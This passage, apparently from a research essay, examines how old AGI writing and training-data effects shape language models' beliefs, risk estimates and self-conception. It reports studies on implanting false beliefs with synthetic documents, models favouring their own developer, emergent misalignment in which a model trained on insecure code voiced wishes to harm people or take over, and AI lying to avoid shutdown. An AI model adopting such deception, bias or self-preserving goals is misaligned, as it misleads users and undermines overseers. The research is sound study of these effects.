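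The researchers also tested whether the model checks a claim's source when it answers. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal activity during a question, which tag the string's definition had carried. The classifier failed with the standard word order. This suggests that trust affects how a model learns a claim, and that the model may keep no usable record of the source afterwards. If large assistants work the same way, telling one to ignore what it learned from old mailing lists may do little.

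### Whether credibility matters in more realistic documents

These experiments used artificial data, and the later evidence is limited. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits a second group, Berglund and colleagues, with a similar finding in 2023. It describes the effect as a model inferring how reliable a source is from how well the source's claims fit the rest of the training data.

In a test with more natural documents, a credible appearance hardly mattered. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody in particular. The model believed the claim about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language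 with everyday words weakened the model's belief on some tests, but it mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

These findings can both be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a whole stage of training to teach their model that a tag predicted the truth. Slocum and colleagues relied on the reputation the institutions already had, and all 40,000 of their documents were consistent with one another.

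When sources draw on one another, as the early AGI writers did, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Learning from one writer's essay helps a model predict what the others wrote, and so lowers its training loss, whether or not the essay is right about AI. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can seem well supported because so many texts repeat them.

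### Putting the web address before the text

Developers usually discard the address of a web page before training, although it is the most obvious clue to the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead began every document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the text after this line. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the finished model would also work on ordinary text. A model that saw addresses until the end did much worse without them.

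With this method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens did as well, on average, as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Gao and colleagues then tried other labels in place of the address.

| Label before each document | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, but with 50% more text | 56.7 |
| Name of the website | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
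| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words, written by a language model | 56.6 |

Each model was trained only once, so a difference of a tenth of a point is probably noise. The most informative result is that random strings worked as well as real addresses. This means the model needed only information about which documents came from the same place, not about Wikipedia's reputation.

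Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. The model may learn which websites are useful and give them more weight, or the grouping may just help it organize what it learns, without ranking the sites by quality. The success of random strings doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the tags in the implicit meta-learning experiments were also random and the model still learned which tag was reliable.

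One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is more relevant to trust than the others because it consists of questions that people often get wrong through popular misconceptions. The website labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But an ordinary model reached 37.8 when trained on more text, and also when trained on better-selected text, so there is little sign that the labels had a special effect on truthfulness.

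The labels did give users some control over the finished model. Without example questions in the prompt, the model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. A developer who trained a model this way could perhaps get fewer answers in the style of 2001 by starting the prompt with the address of a recent machine-learning journal. But Gao and colleagues did not test anything like this, and an address only shows where a text appeared, so LessWrong posts from 2009 and 2026 would have the same one.

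### Labels for quality, topic and date

If labels showing a document's source help a model, labels showing its quality might help even more. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label on a corpus of educational web pages: a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, one of 576 combinations of topic and format, and the page's full URL.

Addresses sped up training, but quality scores and topics didn't, and adding quality scores to the addresses removed the benefit. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for an ordinary model, and it matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With no examples in the prompt, the gain almost disappeared.

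The quality scores may have failed because the corpus had already dropped the low-scoring pages, so the remaining scores varied little. The scores also measure educational value rather than truth, so a clear, well-written essay from 2001 about seed AI might score highly even if its claims are wrong.

Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method, which includes addresses for the first 90% of training and omits them for the rest, and found no improvement on average. They used a different corpus, model and set of tests, and any of these differences could explain the result. Both groups agree that addresses can help, but it is uncertain how much they help and under what conditions.

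Neither group tested dates as labels. Gao and colleagues mention that Dhingra and colleagues used timestamps in 2022 to train models that take account of time. Putting the year at the start of each document would give a model the information that early AGI writing most often loses when it is added to a corpus. It would also leave the old answers available for questions about the past, unlike fine-tuning a finished model toward a target year.

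A year label is useful only if it reflects when the text was written. The crawl date is the easiest to get, but using it could be worse than having no label, because a model might learn the claims of a 2003 essay crawled in 2015 as the views of 2015. Some web addresses contain a better date. For instance, the address of each message in the SL4 archive includes the year and month, so a developer who kept full addresses would also keep those dates.

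A correct date doesn't show whether a claim held up. Accurate labels would place Yudkowsky's failed forecast of a singularity by 2020 within a few years of his more successful view that AI would be useful early on as a programmer's tool. To learn which claim held up better, a model needs text that describes what happened later.

### Documents that say they are false

The most direct correction is a warning on the document itself, such as the note that Yudkowsky put at the top of *The Plan to Singularity*. A person who reads the note will be more careful with everything below it.

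Slocum and colleagues tested whether such a warning works in training. They began every false document with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to give language models a false belief. In another version, they added a summary of the false story that pointed out which parts were wrong.

The warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet the model easily spotted the warning when the researchers showed it one of the documents and asked whether the document was trustworthy.

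Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false belief with one approach, which was to turn the material into conversations where an instruction told the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend they were true. After this training, the model went back to giving the true answer when the instruction was absent. They suspect that it had learned the claims as part of a role. Doing the same with ordinary documents worked less well.

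These results don't carry over exactly to old essays. In his note, Yudkowsky calls much of the plan obsolete, which is different from calling it false, and the note is attached to one document, whereas the experiment used 40,000 about a single claim. But the experiment suggests that a note at the top gives less protection than a human reader would expect. Many copies and quotations of an essay will also lack the note.

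A statement can also keep influencing a model after it has been corrected within the same prompt. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) measured this influence using passages such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the earlier statement made the wrong day more likely relative to the right one, by a factor of about 2 to 10. The correction therefore didn't completely cancel the earlier statement in those models, though this doesn't mean that they usually gave the wrong day.

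### Revised medical advice

Medicine is a good field for studying corrections on a large scale, because professional bodies publish guidelines that replace their old ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* used 721 questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

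| Model | Chose current advice | Chose outdated advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% |

The models clearly favored the current advice, so newer text can override older text when both address the same narrow question. But even the strongest models chose outdated advice about one time in six or seven. The questions also included the year of the guideline, and people rarely include a year when they ask about AGI.

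Accuracy fell steadily from older guidelines to newer ones, with no sudden drop at a model's knowledge cutoff. A likely reason is that other texts take years to cite and repeat a new guideline. A correction to a claim about AI would probably spread through the web slowly too.

Giving a model the new information directly solves most, but not all, of this problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations, showing them each old recommendation with text from the guideline that had revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases but worked it fully into its advice in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%.

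In these failures, the models often left out a condition, such as which patients the new advice applied to, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Keeping outdated content was less common. Qwen3-4B did this in only 5.9% of its answers, and instructing it to prioritize the revised evidence cut this to 4.3%. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 61 of the 144 that only partly reflected the change to be clinically incorrect.

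A model might update its picture of AI in the same partial way. It could correctly state that developers now train large neural networks and still assume that a small team with modest computers will build the first AGI.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for errors or misconduct. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models on 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. He gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

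The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, identified 29 of the 161 retracted papers, or 18%. Gemma 3 identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three models missed the same 125 papers. When a model did report a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong, even when they were detailed. Given the full text of papers from a large comparison set, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers.

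The comparison set happened to include three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED". When given the full text, the models identified these as retracted in eight of nine attempts. So they could use a notice attached to the paper, but they rarely connected a paper with a notice that appeared elsewhere.

The test may understate what the models have learned, because they often replied that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, as if the question were only about that text. It also didn't measure whether they treated the papers' findings as true. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to that question with an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answers confidently but takes too little account of later corrections to the research.

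### Claims that nobody withdrew

Medical guidelines and scientific papers, unlike early claims about AGI, have somebody whose job is to withdraw them. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a 2025 European urology guideline removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its American approval for that use.

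| What is out of date | How people usually mark the change |
|---|---|
| A medical recommendation | The same organization publishes a replacement with a date |
| A scientific paper | The journal publishes a notice and often changes the title |
| A function in a programming library | The documentation calls it deprecated, and code that uses it eventually fails |
| An early claim about AGI | Usually nobody marks it |

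Outdated code is easier to detect than an outdated answer about AGI, because code can be tested by running it. If a model writes code with a function that no longer exists, the code fails when someone runs it, and developers can use such failures as feedback in post-training.

Most people who stopped expecting programmers to write an AI's first concepts by hand started writing about other things without publishing a correction. Exceptions include Yudkowsky's notes on his own early work and the tag that LessWrong editors put on the page about seed AI. A corpus may therefore contain many statements of the old view and very few that say it was wrong. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims conflict, models tend to favor the one that appears more often in their training data.

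In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a false belief fades when the training data stops repeating it. They trained models on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", mixed in with true ones. Then they continued training on text that didn't mention the countries involved. The false answers didn't fade. In one set of Qwen models, they rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts.

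Training on the true statements worked much better. Afterwards, the models preferred the right capital in 98.8% of comparisons. They could also use the facts again in a guessing game, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about a country's capital and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. Their answers led to the right city 82.7% of the time, and they did not do consistently worse than models that had never seen the false statements.

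The damage lasted longer when the false statements had replaced the true ones. After extra training, these models again preferred the right capital, but in the game they led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. Models that had the same extra training but had never been trained on the false statements did so 88.4% of the time. This worst result probably doesn't apply to a web corpus, which is more like the mixed case because old claims about AI appear alongside newer text.

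For AGI, it is hard to decide what counts as a true statement of the same fact. "The capital of France is Paris" directly contradicts "The capital of France is Berlin." A paper about training a neural network contradicts Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI only if the reader already knows that both are about how to build a capable AI. The corpus has a huge amount of recent text on how developers train models, which probably corrects answers to questions such as "How do people build AI?" It may do much less to correct answers about seed AI, because most recent papers never use the term. In that case, those papers would be more like the text that left the false capitals in place.

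A false detail can also disappear from a model's answers while the story around it remains. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 summaries and briefings about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 gave the number 183.

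The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Posts with the phrase "arrests for arson" taught the model the arson story even when they gave the correct figure of 24, while posts that described the charges accurately didn't, even with the figure of 183. Checking a model for the failed dates in early AGI writing is therefore not enough, because the model might never mention 2010 and still describe AGI as a program that a few people will design by hand and then leave to rewrite itself.

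These experiments suggest that people who maintain old pages about AI would do better to state the current facts than to only label a page outdated. An editor of the seed AI page could write, "Developers did not build today's AI systems by programming their concepts by hand; they trained large neural networks on text." That sentence includes both the old idea and what happened instead, and it still makes sense if someone copies it without the rest of the page. A filter like the one used for C4 would also keep it because it is a full sentence ending in a period, but would delete a two-word tag.

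## What models say about AI risk, and whose views that matches

Researchers can check whose opinions a model's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI most resembles, though nobody can yet check the estimate against the facts. This comparison is one way to look for the influence of early AGI writing. A small group of people wrote much of the older text about dangerous AI, and a model might give their views more weight than its users would want.

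A group is **overrepresented** in a model's answers if its views carry more weight there than the group has among the people whose judgment the user is looking for:

overrepresentation = weight of the group's views in the answer / the group's share of those people

Suppose 9% of AI experts are safety researchers, who work on preventing AI from causing harm, and a model's answer gives their views a weight of 27%. The answer overrepresents safety researchers by a factor of three if the user wants to know what AI experts think, but gives them too little weight if the user wants to know what safety researchers think.

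### One question, 241 models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question comes from Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk also asked each model for a range it was 90% sure of, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a brief explanation of its answer. Each model answered without web access, five times at each reasoning setting it offers.

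The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 were much more divided. Their median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The models agree with one another much more closely than the researchers do, and the method explains only a little of this difference. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation, while each researcher answered once. Judging by how much the models' answers changed from run to run, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of the reported 4.6, still far below the researchers' 23.

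The models' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping text and many share a developer. They may all have learned roughly the same summary of what people have written. Kauk also thinks the estimates probably aren't independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

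The models' estimates are also becoming more alike. Their standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones. More expensive models gave higher estimates, though newer ones didn't. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough stand-in for capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' ranges.

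### Which group to compare them with

The models' estimate is twice the median researcher's and about a third lower than the researchers' mean. Both comparisons use the same 1,321 people. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

Researchers' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a random subset of researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question.

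Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before it began. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a somewhat different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked about an "existential catastrophe" on the assumption that human-level AI would exist at some point.

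| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the models | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| AGI conference participants, 2012 | Existential catastrophe, given human-level AI | not reported | 24% |
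| Most-cited AI researchers, 2013 | The same | not reported | 8% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | not reported |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | not reported |

The averages allow a rough estimate of overrepresentation. If a model's answer m were a mix of two groups' averages, a and b, the weight of the first group would be

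w = (m − b) / (a − b)

If the models' 10.2% is treated as a weighted average of the AGI conference participants' 24% and the most-cited researchers' 8%, then w, the weight on the AGI participants, is about 0.14. The models therefore underrepresent the AGI participants relative to their 42% share of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but overrepresent them relative to their share of all AI researchers, which was surely much less than 14%. The calculation is only an illustration, since the questions differ and a model could produce 10% in many other ways.

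Results from a 2022 forecasting tournament do not settle whose estimates of AI risk to trust. The tournament brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the two groups' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten. But the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

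The human answers in Kauk's comparison are also three years older than the models' answers. In 2023 about 35% of researchers said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, but researchers may well give higher estimates of extinction risk now than they did in 2023.

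### Loss of control, and why experts disagree

The models agreed even more closely about the cause. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI in 10%, and failures within organizations in 1%. They almost never chose malicious use.

This looks like the danger early AGI writers described, in which an AI pursues its own goal and nobody can stop it. But the researchers in the 2023 survey didn't choose from the same list, so there is no human figure to compare with the 88%. The list came from an overview of catastrophic risks by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Its description of loss of control mentions agents "far more intelligent than humans", which may have made that option seem the best fit for a question about extinction.

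A broader group of experts had more varied concerns. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to pick the three AI risks that most worried them for the next five years. Only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, while 24% picked concentration of power and 22% picked disinformation. Their answers differ from the models' partly because of the question, since disinformation could do great harm by 2030 but is unlikely to cause human extinction.

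Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the beliefs behind their disagreement about existential risk. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a tool that people can control, and experts in the other see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

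| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups hardly differ on self-preservation, although it is one of the best-known ideas in early AGI writing. They differ most on whether risks are overstated and whether people could turn AI off. A model that predicts self-preservation therefore gives an answer that many academics would give too, while one that predicts people could not turn AI off is closer to safety researchers. But the averages for safety researchers come from at most ten people, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship that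 supported Field's survey.

Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had *heard* of it, so a model that learns from the abstract will get this wrong.) Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated.

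Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may read more about safety. Field gave the participants short articles on AI, including some that warned of its dangers, and their opinions barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

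If most experts rarely use the term "instrumental convergence", a model probably learned the idea mainly from people who take it seriously, much as it learned about seed AI mainly from the early circle.

### How researchers compare models with people

The method of comparing models with opinion surveys goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, in the whole population and in each of 60 groups.

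Their score for one question is

alignment = 1 − d / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, and d is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone picks the first. A model that always picks the second option scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0. The final score is the average over all questions.

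Because the method compares whole distributions, a model can match a group's typical answer and still represent it badly. If a model always put extinction risk at 5%, it would match the median researcher but miss the disagreement among researchers. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar problem in an OpenAI model that gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. Telling models to answer as members of a group helped only modestly.

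*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to other countries with 2,556 questions from international surveys. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) added a comparison over time, using 75 questions from three successive rounds of the World Values Survey, the first of which began in 2005. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent round best.

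This is evidence that old text doesn't dominate models' opinions in general. But the survey covers subjects such as religion, politics and ethics, which people have written a lot about recently. A model could have up-to-date views on these and still have old ones on a narrow subject such as seed AI.

### Three explanations for the 10%

Early writing about AI safety could explain why loss of control comes up so often in models' answers, but recent writing could explain it equally well. The early writing doesn't explain the models' estimate of 10%. Many of the early texts argue that the danger is real without giving a probability, and the people most worried about AI tend to give far higher ones. Field cites an estimate of 99% by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

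Published polls are a better explanation for the number. The survey question and its results were online before developers trained most of these models, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk counted words, so the 18% includes explanations that said only that experts disagree. A model may also have relied on a poll without mentioning it. Models that copied the median answer to this exact question would have said 5%, but the median for the question about losing control was 10%. Grace and colleagues also reported that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 10% figure is easy to remember and repeat, and a model could have picked it up from any of these results.

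Post-training could also produce a moderate, uniform answer, because developers reward models for sounding balanced. It can certainly change models' opinions. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback moved toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. They also cite a 2022 report that Anthropic's models denied that AI was an existential threat, which is very different from what models say now. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared open models before and after post-training, and found that all of them switched from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans.

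Models' forecasts about AI can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was OpenAI. They showed a similar bias when a user asked whether language models would lead to AGI and quoted a tweet that tagged one of the companies. GPT models showed no such bias. The researchers suspect that current post-training partly causes the bias, but they didn't test this.

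Models also favor AI in ordinary advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) report that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary estimates by about 10%. So the same models may promote AI as a career and put the chance that it ends humanity at one in ten. Early AGI writing similarly combined enthusiasm and alarm, but so do the public statements of today's AI companies.

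Kauk tested only models that had been through post-training, so the results can't separate the three explanations. Other experiments could.

| Comparison | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Base and post-trained versions of the same model | If the base model already favors 10% and loss of control, post-training isn't the main cause |
| Models trained with and without published estimates of extinction risk | If the answers spread out when the estimates are missing, the number comes from polls |
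| Models trained with and without early AGI writing, with recent safety writing in both | If fewer answers name loss of control when the early writing is missing, it still has an influence |
| Questions about AI risk that no poll has asked | If models still agree closely, they aren't just repeating a published figure |

The easiest comparison would be between base and post-trained models, because some developers publish both. Researchers would give the base model an unfinished sentence, such as "I would put the probability of human extinction from AI at", and record the probability it assigned to each number. They would need to try many such sentences, since a base model might continue one as a newspaper article and another as a forum post.

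The experiments that remove text would require training new models. Researchers would have to remove copies and quotations as well as the originals, and replace them with the same amount of other text. The models would also have to be large enough to give meaningful answers.

### Whether the early AGI writers were first

Admirers of the early AGI circle often say that its members saw the danger of AI before anyone else and that events have proved them right. A model trained on the circle's writing may repeat both claims as historical fact.

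Several well-known scientists had published similar warnings decades earlier.

| Year | Who | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing, a founder of computer science | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control at some stage |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics | If people can't interrupt a fast machine, they must be sure its purpose is the one they really want |
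| 1965 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it told them how to keep it under control |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Human extinction is one possible result of creating greater-than-human intelligence |

Wiener illustrated the problem with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Yudkowsky made much the same point in his 2007 story about the burning building. Many readers now know the thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis from LessWrong, but a leading AI textbook credits it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

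Worry about AI was also familiar to ordinary computer scientists almost thirty years before SL4 opened. Müller and Bostrom quote a 1972 poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Among those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie published few details of the poll.

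The circle has a better claim to being the first to develop the idea. Turing and Good wrote a few sentences about the danger, while Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom tried to explain in detail why an AI with a harmless-looking goal might resist correction and what designers could do about it. They also gave the subject much of its vocabulary, and the Singularity Institute was probably the first organization to work on it full-time. Members of the circle don't all claim more than this in their own histories of the idea, and Muehlhauser's goes back to 1863.

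### Whether they were right

Many AI researchers now take the problem seriously. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the researchers who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. That result supports the early writers' view that the problem deserved attention, but it doesn't show that their worst predictions will come true.

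The circle had other urgent worries that people now mention less often. Yudkowsky, for example, set 2010 as his target for a seed AI because he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnological weapons, which still haven't appeared. A history that includes the warning about AI but leaves out the one about nanotechnology makes the group's foresight look better than it was.

Some of the frankest accounts of the AI risk community's mistakes come from the community itself. In autobiographical posts from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He later considered this a grave mistake. Garfinkel's 2022 review of Yudkowsky's failed predictions appeared on a forum whose readers largely shared Yudkowsky's concern about AI risk. A model that had learned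 only the community's arguments, without these later accounts, would miss some of the community's best self-criticism.

Outsiders with very different opinions of the circle have said that it helped bring about the AGI projects it was predicting. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, partly as praise, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accused Extropianism, transhumanism and related movements of driving the race to build AGI, and traced these movements' ideas back to eugenics. If they are right about the circle's influence, the arrival of well-funded AGI projects is weaker evidence of its foresight.

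Other critics think the early writers drew attention to the wrong danger. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it stems from "rogue AI", when the real threat was slow damage to society from causes such as fake news and inequality. A second respondent, reacting to one of the articles, compared its reasoning to Kurzweil's extrapolations from trends in computer chips. These are individual comments, but a model's answer would leave out views like these if it presented loss of control as the only serious concern.

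### Testing the history that models tell

Kauk and the opinion studies didn't test models on where the worry about AI came from, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so systematically, though it would be fairly easy.

Researchers could first ask historians to list who deserves credit for each idea, using documents with known dates and without seeing any model's answers. The list should credit the first statement of an idea separately from the first detailed argument for it, since Wiener might deserve credit for one and Omohundro for the other. The researchers would then ask many models questions such as "Who first warned that machines might take control from people?" and count how often each name appears. If the early AGI circle received 60% of the credit in the models' answers and 30% in the historians' list, the models would overrepresent it by a factor of two.

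Each question should have two versions, one in plain words and one in the circle's vocabulary. "Who came up with instrumental convergence?" strongly suggests Omohundro or Bostrom, while "Who first pointed out that a machine might resist being switched off?" could more easily be answered with an earlier writer. If models credited Turing and Wiener only when asked the plain version, the vocabulary would be causing part of the bias.

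A second set of questions would cover what the early writers got right and wrong. The researchers could list equal numbers of successful and failed predictions, all similarly prominent in the original texts, and count how many of each the models mentioned. A model that mentioned the warning about AI but not the one about nanotechnology would have learned a version of the history that makes the early writers look more accurate than they were.

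To find the source of any bias, researchers could run the test on models with public training data and count how often each name appears in that data next to a warning about AI. They should also ask similar questions about another subject, such as the discovery of global warming. If models gave too much credit to later popularizers on that subject too, the cause would probably be a general preference for famous names, and early AGI writing would need no special correction.

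## How writing about AI affects what a model takes itself to be

A language model is an AI, so writing about AI may affect how it behaves as well as what it says about the subject. Suppose the training data contains many stories and essays in which an AI lies to avoid being switched off. A model will learn that people expect this of an AI. If it has also learned that it is an AI, it may lie in the same situation.

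AI researchers call a model misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers didn't intend. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post saying that powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. This hypothesis is called **self-fulfilling misalignment**. If it is right, early writing about AGI could have helped cause the behavior it warned about.

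### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how writing about AI could affect what a model takes itself to be. To continue a story, a base model has to predict what each character will do, which requires some picture of what that character believes and wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or **personas**, based on real and fictional people and AI systems. According to the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

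On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. A strict version of the idea treats training as an update of probabilities:

P(persona | reply) ∝ P(persona) × P(reply | persona)

Here P(persona) is the probability of a persona before the example, P(reply | persona) is the probability that this persona would give the reply, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 99% that it is careful. A malicious assistant would put a security flaw in a program half the time, and a careful one 1% of the time. After one training example with such a flaw, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 34%. After two, it is about 96%.

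These numbers are invented, but an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues had a similar result. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when other researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly, presumably because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code if asked. The same reasoning could explain why the model that learned outdated bird names behaved as if it were living in the 19th century.

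Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also teaches a model some new things. But it still helps explain how writing about AI would affect a model. Early in post-training, the model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and what it has read about AI determines which personas initially seem likely.

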